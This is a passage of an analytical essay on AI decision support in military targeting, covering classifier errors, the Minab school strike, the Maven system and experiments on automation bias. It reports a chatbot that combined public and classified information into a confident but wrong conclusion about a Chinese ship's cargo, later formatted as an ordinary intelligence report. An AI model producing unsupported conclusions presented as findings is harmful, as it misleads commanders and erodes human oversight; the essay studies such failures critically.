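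Being able to ask a lieutenant for his reasons is less of an advantage than it seems, because the reasons people give are not always the ones that moved them. Engineers can also test a classifier by erasing the mast from the picture, running the classifier again and seeing whether the score falls, then doing the same with the lorries and the wall. This would not work on a lieutenant, who would remember the original picture. The advantage of a person is mostly one of degree, and partly the convenience of having him closer at hand than the engineers.

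One difference in kind is accountability. The lieutenant answers for what he says and could lose his post over it, which gives him a reason to mention his doubts, whereas nobody can hold the machine's score of 0.91 to account. But this affects candour and blame more than the officer's chance of spotting a mistake.

### Satellites, source grades and finished reports

Leaders have relied on satellites and intercepted calls for decades without understanding how either works. Humphreys notes that philosophers of science have long debated whether someone who uses an instrument needs to know how it turns input into output, so it would be odd to demand this of a president. War on the Rocks responds that most earlier technology affected only the input to a human decision, whereas AI reaches the conclusion itself. A satellite delivered a picture, and an interpreter who understood cloud, shadow and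 camouflage explained what it showed. The president didn't need to know anything about satellites because the interpreter did. If a classifier takes over the interpreter's work, there may be nobody left in the chain with that knowledge.

Supplying a classification differs in kind from supplying evidence, but the difference predates AI. War on the Rocks names two partial exceptions: radar, which changed how militaries recognise targets, and automated air defences, which complete engagements without human intervention within limits that a person set in advance. Some AI also does not supply classifications of this kind. For example, software that only sorts photographs by date leaves a person to interpret them.

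Intelligence staffs could grade AI output for reliability, as they grade informants, but a single grade would mislead. An image classifier might deserve a B for barracks in the country its training pictures came from and an E for walled yards elsewhere. The same is true of an informant, who may understand troop movements but not chemistry. An army could grade both by subject, provided that somebody had tested the classifier on each subject.

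Rating the information itself is harder because the rating depends on confirmation from other sources. After one flag from the classifier, the odds that a site is military are 9 to 99, or 8.3 per cent. A flag from a second system, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, would multiply those odds by nine, to 81 to 99, or 45 per cent. Running the same classifier again on the same picture adds no evidence. An officer who reads two reports that call the compound military, and does not know that both rely on the same classifier, may think the claim is more than five times as likely as it is.

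A single system can also repeat one error across many cases. Suppose a district has 500 civilian buildings, including 50 water depots, and a team of analysts and a classifier each mislabel 50 of the buildings as military. If the analysts' mistakes fall at random, about five will be depots, but the classifier might make the same mistake on all 50 depots. Strikes based on the classifier's labels could then end the district's water supply rather than damage it.

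Faster strikes would leave people less time to notice a repeated error. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a rate widely cited for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, leaves roughly 86 seconds for each decision. Each decision may have had longer, because staffs can work in parallel. The figure suggests how fast a repeated error could spread, but it is not evidence that one did.

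Human intelligence can also repeat an error, so the difference is one of degree. Curveball alone was the source of about 100 reports, and analysts who share an assumption tend to make the same mistake. Repeated errors are easier to find than scattered ones, because an engineer who learns of one mislabelled depot can search for the other 49 instead of having to discover each mistake separately.

The distinction seems to vanish once an analyst writes the output into a report. A general who reads the false description "the military compound" can't tell whether it came from an informant or a classifier. Freiman (2024) proposes the term "AI-testimony" for output that has propositional content, that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that people perceive as similar to a human's. A chatbot's paragraph no longer fits this definition once an analyst pastes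 it into a briefing, because the analyst is directly involved, but it then looks even more like a person's work. Schneider's remark about seeing less of where the data come from applies most to the general.

For the general, a machine's error is simply bad intelligence, but the army has to distinguish the two because they have different remedies. If an informant lied, the army can drop him and withdraw his reports. If a classifier mislabels a depot, someone has to recheck the labels on every similar building and perhaps retrain the classifier. An army that cannot tell which of these happened may fire an analyst and keep using the classifier.

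Officers also tend to have less practice discounting a classifier's output than a person's claims. Most people have learned over a lifetime to allow for a boastful colleague, and armies formally grade informants. Officers could gain similar practice with classifiers, as people did with calculators, so this difference is one of degree and may be temporary. It could also persist, because a colleague's weaknesses usually change slowly, but a software update can change a classifier's overnight. An officer who had learned to doubt its results for buildings with walled yards would then be doubting the wrong buildings.

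### Two tests

People and machines can both misclassify true data, so it is more useful to sort errors by what would have prevented them. It helps to ask whether the error would disappear if the inputs were true and current, and whether the decision would change if the decision maker knew the system's error pattern.

| Would the error vanish with true, current inputs? | Would knowing the error pattern change the decision? | Invented example | Type of problem |
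|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The picture is three years old and shows the barracks that then occupied the site. The software labels it correctly, and the officer would have no reason to doubt the label even if she knew its weaknesses. | Bad intelligence |
| Yes | Yes | Cloud hides the compound, so the software labels last year's picture and displays today's date. An officer who knew that it does this would ask when the satellite took the picture. | Bad intelligence and a misunderstood system |
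| No | Yes | The picture is accurate and from this morning. An officer who knew that the software mistakes walled yards with masts for barracks would telephone the water authority. | Misunderstood system |
| No | No | The picture is equally accurate, but a commander has decided to strike every flagged site by dawn and to accept the mistakes. | Accepted risk |

The five-step argument describes the officer who needed to telephone the water authority. In the cloud case, either a new picture or a better-informed officer would have prevented the strike, so people who blame the data and those who blame the software can both be right.

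"Accepted risk" does not fit every case in which both answers are no. Both would be no for the loan officer who knew his software's weakness and deferred to it, but unlike the commander, he had not decided to accept any particular number of mistakes. Both would also be no for an officer misled by a failure that fit no known pattern. To separate these cases, an investigator has to find out what each person knew and why they went ahead.

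Hindsight can also distort answers to the question about knowledge, because after a disaster few decision makers will say they would have approved the strike anyway. The answer also depends on what exactly the decision maker is supposed to have known. She might still have approved the strike if told that the system was "accurate in 90 per cent of cases", but phoned to check if told that it "often mistakes water depots for barracks". An investigator who applies the test should state what knowledge it assumes.

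Both questions also apply to human analysts. Suppose an analyst looks at an accurate picture from this morning and identifies the depot as a command post, as he does with nearly every building that has a mast. Better pictures would not have prevented the mistake, but an officer who knew his habit would have looked again. His error is the same type as the software's, but an officer who has worked with him for two years is much more likely to know about it.

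## Five incidents that test the distinction

Real incidents are harder to classify than invented ones because outsiders rarely learn exactly what each person saw and knew. The same two questions still apply: whether accurate, current inputs would have prevented the error, and whether the decision maker would have chosen differently knowing how the system tends to err.

### The false missile alarm, 1983

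Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where officers monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

Petrov gave his reasons in later interviews, including Pavel Aksenov's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) for the BBC. He did not believe the United States would start a war with five missiles, and operators who looked for other signs of a launch had found none. He had also worked on the system as an engineer, and he thought the authorities had put it into service too early.

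Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm. The satellites recorded the light correctly, but the software classified it as rocket exhaust, so better inputs would not have helped. Petrov's knowledge of the system did help, but less directly than people often assume. He knew the system was immature, which made him readier to believe the other evidence, but he did not know that clouds could cause a false alarm. He admitted he was never completely sure, and he thought a colleague with a purely military education would have passed the alarm on. Keating suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons have someone like Petrov in mind, but few officers know their equipment as he did.

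### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), presents this as a case of misplaced trust in a computer. In his account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the crew believed it.

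The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found nearly the opposite. Recorded data showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending and sending a military code, and they, not Aegis, identified it as an F-14. Fogarty's report suggests that stress and "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously fitting data to what one expects, played a part. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew knew that Iran had F-14s at the airport the airliner had left.

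The equipment made the mistake easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive figures on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have suggested that Aegis had also reassigned the airliner's original track number to another aircraft, which was descending, so a sailor who used the old number could have read an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft. A sailor had left his identification equipment set to the airport after the airliner left, so the military code he received probably came from a plane on the ground. He would have discounted the code if he had remembered that the equipment did not follow a moving aircraft.

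Apart from that detail, neither question fits the case well, because both concern system errors, and the system's data were correct. A crew with automation bias would have believed the display, and the passengers would probably have lived.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

In the Iraq war incident, the error came from the system itself. A Patriot battery is an air-defence unit whose computer sorts radar tracks into categories such as aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, one of these computers classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

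The British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004) lists several causes. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a descending aircraft. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had no link to the wider network that might have corrected the misidentification. The crew had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

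Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 after its computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers had told the crew only to ready the launchers, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired without a further command. The crew therefore accepted the computer's classification without quite deciding to.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attack. In Iraq there were nine enemy missiles to engage and about 41,000 coalition flights. With so few missiles among so many friendly flights, even a very reliable classifier was likely to misclassify some friendly aircraft as threats.

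A working identification signal would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew that knew how broad the computer's criteria for a missile were might have saved it too. The incident therefore resembles the invented case in which software put today's date on last year's picture.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while children were in class. President Trump at first blamed Iran. But ProPublica pointed out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, and a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission later determined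 that the school was "the intended point of impact". This means that somebody had approved a strike on that building and the missiles had not strayed from a neighbouring target.

Reported death tolls differ. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, a total of 182, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In March, Michigan Public reported at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Bloomberg later reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

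The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The main American target database still listed the school as an IRGC facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that this entry was out of date. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

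An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were 10 or 20 years old. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had exposed much the same weakness.

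It is less clear what the targeting staff saw. NDTV cites a New York Times report that they used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the football pitch had been visible for at least a year, so the imagery may have been older than reported or not sharp enough. Alternatively, someone may have misclassified a picture of the school as a naval facility because the database had led them to expect one. In that case, newer imagery might not have helped.

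### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System is a command and intelligence platform that Palantir built for the American military. It uses satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and the Pentagon gave it long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging items in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system, which can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets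 in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month.

The Pentagon had measured some of Maven's limits. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These numbers may be out of date, and they cover only object recognition, so knowing them would not have better prepared a commander for Minab, where the weakness was the age of a database entry.

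Reports differ on whether AI chose the school. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say a fixed site like this would have come from a list compiled over decades by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Military lawyers would have scrutinised the list, and people would have reviewed each target again in the day or two before the strike. These sources think AI might even have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite pictures, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

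Separating the decision steps makes the accounts easier to reconcile. People, not Maven, classified the compound as military years before the war. The entry then went into Maven along with other potential targets, and the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day, according to NDTV. Maven may therefore have helped to choose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cautions that nothing reported so far shows an AI system choosing on its own to attack the school.

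Staff may, however, have left the checking to Maven. Officials told Bloomberg that some military personnel expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. It is unclear where the expectation came from, but people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users often understand such tools differently from the contract terms. An officer who believed that Maven checked the age of records would naturally have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the records were current. If she therefore neglected other available evidence, such as a recent satellite image, she made an error of omission.

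CNN's sources give a different account. According to The New Arab, three of them said that the military, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, even though the target-development platform contained alerts. People who see an alert and go ahead have not assumed that it was safe to proceed because there was no warning. The two accounts may concern different software or different people, but they lead to different answers.

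| Account | Would a current record have prevented the strike? | Would knowing Maven's limits have changed the decision? | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts overlooked the school (Albergotti) | Yes | No, because people had classified the site | Bad intelligence |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data (NDTV) | Yes | Probably, for those staff | Bad intelligence and a misunderstood system |
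| Staff ignored warnings to re-verify (The New Arab) | Yes | No, because they already had a warning | Bad intelligence and an accepted risk |

The outdated record appears in all three accounts, so it is the best-supported cause. The evidence that staff relied too much on AI comes mainly from anonymous officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. On present evidence, Minab is mainly a case of bad intelligence, and over-reliance on Maven is a plausible contributing cause.

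### Haste, and the checks that nobody made

The entry had been wrong for years, and officials told Bloomberg that the urgency of the administration's order left less time to finalise targets before the war. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is not known whether Central Command used it.

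There were also fewer people to object. NDTV reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require them to.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews, who had about a minute. The United States chose when to start the war, and the school had been visible from above for years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from responding to an attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the strike violated the laws of war and could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions.

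Greater speed can also cause more disasters without making any single decision worse. By the Pentagon's count, one target in 900 was in the wrong place in the 1999 campaign that included the Belgrade bombing. At that rate, 13,000 targets would include about 14 such errors. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told him that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

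### Official findings and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon's findings remain secret. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. In May the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). That month he also said the school stood on an active cruise missile base, which is hard to reconcile with the walls separating the two. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting.

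In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, although other officials had for months described it as nearly complete. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release.

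In September, the United Nations mission reported reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime. According to NDTV, the mission's report states that the United States had a duty to do "everything feasible" to check whether the school was a military target, and that its failure to do so went beyond negligence. The finding does not depend on how large a part AI played, because the duty to verify a target applies whether a clerk or software mislabeled it.

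Palantir has meanwhile modified Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public sources of data on where civilians are, and AI checks on what a building is used for. It adds that some defence officials and experts privately still consider the chance of a repeat high.

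A check against public sources might well have found the Minab school. But staff who once expected Maven to catch outdated records, apparently without good reason, now have some reason to expect it. They will be more inclined to assume a record is current if Maven doesn't flag it, so they need to know how many outdated records the new check misses.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

The false classification at Minab came from people, but in an incident from the same war that CNN made public on 18 September 2026, it came from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military in the spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

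Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out. Officials looked at the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation. They found that AI had helped produce it and that it misdescribed the cargo, and called off the operation.

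The analyst faced an error made by the chatbot. If the intelligence about the manifest was accurate, better inputs would not have prevented the mistake. An analyst who knew that language models can combine scattered facts into a confident but unsupported conclusion would probably have gone back to the manifest. Neither point is certain. One of the intercepts may have been misleading, in which case bad intelligence contributed to the mistake. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misinterpreted the information.

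Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias, which is plausible but goes beyond the known facts. Automation bias requires contrary evidence that the analyst could have checked, and nobody has disclosed what the manifest contained or how much time the analyst had. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot's conclusion as made up. If so, reading the manifest might have exposed the error at once. But if the manifest listed an industrial pump that could serve either a chemical plant or a uranium plant, and the chatbot misclassified it, the analyst would have found the pump listed as the chatbot described and might have needed an engineer to see the mistake.

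The commanders had a document formatted like any other, and they treated it as accurate. The use of AI came to light only under later scrutiny, so they probably checked the document as they would a human analyst's work, if they checked it at all. This is hidden offloading, and it changes the answers to both questions. The analyst's inputs were the manifest and the intercepts, whereas a commander's input was the finished report, which was false.

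| Position in the chain | Would true inputs have prevented the error? | Would knowing the chatbot's error pattern have changed the decision? | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who queried the chatbot | Probably not | Probably | Misunderstood system |
| Commander who read the finished report | Yes | No, because he did not know that a chatbot was involved | Bad intelligence |
| Commander who read the same report with a note about the chatbot (hypothetical) | Yes | Possibly | Bad intelligence and a misunderstood system |

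The commanders needed to know that the conclusion came from a chatbot. The formatting tool made the chatbot's output look like an analyst's finding, but the commanders would have been just as badly informed if the analyst had typed the report by hand in the same format.

People eventually caught the error. Nobody has explained what prompted them to look, so it is impossible to tell whether a routine check worked or the military was lucky.

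Much else is unconfirmed. The story depends on CNN's unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, responded to CNN's questions. Four sources said the military moved towards an interception, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that only two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not specify where it was bound. The remark that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement of what might have happened.

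The chatbot is also unidentified. It may have been a commercial product or a government one, though Hindustan Times reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all retell CNN's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Some have also made it more dramatic. TechRadar's headline, for example, described the components of a weapons programme as "nuclear arms on board".

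The conditions for a repeat are common. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI service, within five months. Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and intelligence experts told CNN that the United States has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before.

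## What experiments show about people who receive AI advice

Incidents like the one with the Chinese ship become public when something goes wrong or nearly does, so they can't show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Experimenters can count how often people catch mistakes and how often they miss them, because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Several have done this with soldiers, cadets, doctors and members of the public, and their main findings conflict. In some studies, people gave up correct judgments after a machine gave them random advice, while in another, military personnel trusted software less than they trusted a colleague.

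### Friend or enemy, in ten seconds

The largest military study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

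Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. To test the prediction, they combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top.

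This fits the predicted curve, but it measures how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. People with a moderate AI background may have corrected more of their own mistakes as well as accepted more of the adviser's. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the 20 per cent rate among people with the least AI background as a lean towards aversion, and the 16 per cent rate among those with the most as balanced reliance, although the latter group followed the AI least of all. Some evidence supports their interpretation. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a wrong answer, rather than replacing a right one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

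The top of the curve is also based on data from few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

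### West Point cadets, and what the percentages count

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted automation bias when a participant abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Automation bias occurred in 3.9 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 9.0 per cent of the comparison group's.

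These are percentages of rounds, not of people. The error could not occur in about half of those rounds because the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rate for only the rounds with wrong advice.

| Rounds counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Only those with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |

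Even the second row includes rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, so neither 3.9 nor 9.0 per cent measures how often people give in when the AI is wrong. If 70 per cent of first answers were right, the public abandoned about 26 per cent of the right answers that the AI contradicted. The cadets did about twice as well as the public by either measure in the table.

The figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable and give little indication of how common it is. Kahn and colleagues report it in 45.1 per cent of the public's rounds and 44.4 per cent of the cadets', and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the advice was correct in only about 800 of the public's rounds and 260 of the cadets', so the reported 718 and 229 cases would mean that both groups rejected correct advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe.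 Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as changing one's answer to match it, so they may have counted people who already had the right answer as rejecting the AI's advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain why the cadets made fewer errors, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved this. The cadets scored 77 per cent during practice, against 52 per cent for the public, though the gap in automation bias remained after adjustment for these scores. The cadets also took part three years later than the public, when chatbots were widely used, and volunteered in return for a little course credit.

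The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5 per cent) as from a human analyst (6.1 per cent). The public showed no significant difference either. Both groups may therefore have been responding to advice in general, in which case much of this "automation bias" would be closer to anchoring.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described testing as still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged confidence, and it would be a sensible habit outside a laboratory, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others. An army that certified a classifier after tests in the wrong country could mislead its officers in the same way.

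The study measured only errors of commission. When no advice came, participants moved on without a second chance to answer, so the researchers could not test errors of omission.

### A replica of a targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky reconstructed the interface of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software. The researchers found no evidence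 of automation bias.

Shereshevsky's study is the best available evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply approve an AI system's recommendations. He complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated this assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence. He warns that his result comes from a single study with clear limits.

One limit of the comparison he describes is that it contrasts two sources of information, not right and wrong recommendations. An officer can trust software less than she trusts a colleague and still accept far too many of its mistakes. Suppose officers approve 70 per cent of strikes recommended by an analyst and 60 per cent of identical strikes recommended by software. They show aversion to the software, but if every target is a water depot that should not be struck, they have still approved 60 per cent of its mistaken recommendations.

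The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which tell the user what a recommendation is based on. A commenter on Schneier's post described these as three pieces of source data. According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human officers, and according to the abstract, the features also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the software deserves as much trust as the officers. An explanation of the depot's label could accurately list the wall, the lorries and the mast, and still make a wrong classification more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

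The finding is hard to reconcile with +972 Magazine's account of officers who approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds. Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a plan by Shereshevky, Gross and Shandler for what appears to be the same project, describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Survey participants have no superior pressing them for more targets. Lavender's users also said they had accepted its error rate as a matter of policy, and an officer who distrusts software may still follow such a policy.

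Aversion does not necessarily lead to fewer strikes either. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If officers rejected nine out of ten of the system's recommendations, they would still approve about 1,800 a year.

### Where people gave way

An experiment on simulated drone strikes points in the opposite direction. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 people a series of eight pictures, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four pictures carried an enemy symbol and four an ally symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which described itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again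 and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications and 61.9 per cent of their decisions about whether to kill, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot agreed, these figures imply that they changed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they were not following the robot blindly. Their accuracy still fell because they started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

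Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants did overestimate the robot, and those who rated it as more intelligent followed it more. But when an independent adviser contradicts a person who is right 72 per cent of the time, and the adviser is equally accurate, the person has only an even chance of being right. It is then reasonable for anyone who believes the adviser is slightly better to change their answer, and participants received no feedback that could have corrected this belief. The symbol had also vanished, so they could check the advice only against their memory. Under the definition used here, changing their answers was therefore deference under uncertainty rather than automation bias. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task was not a model of real target identification.

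Medical studies test professionals who can examine the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
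|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That group included only five of the 27 radiologists, and readers in a test have no patients to call back. Results were more mixed in the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, where AI advice improved almost as many estimates as it made worse.

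Errors in a language model's advice can similarly mislead doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower. The trial was small, and written cases leave out the patient, who might have mentioned something that exposed the error. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, wrong chatbot answers also sharply reduced accuracy on puzzles in a much larger group without medical training.

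In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when disagreeing took more effort, that is, when they had to correct the errors they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

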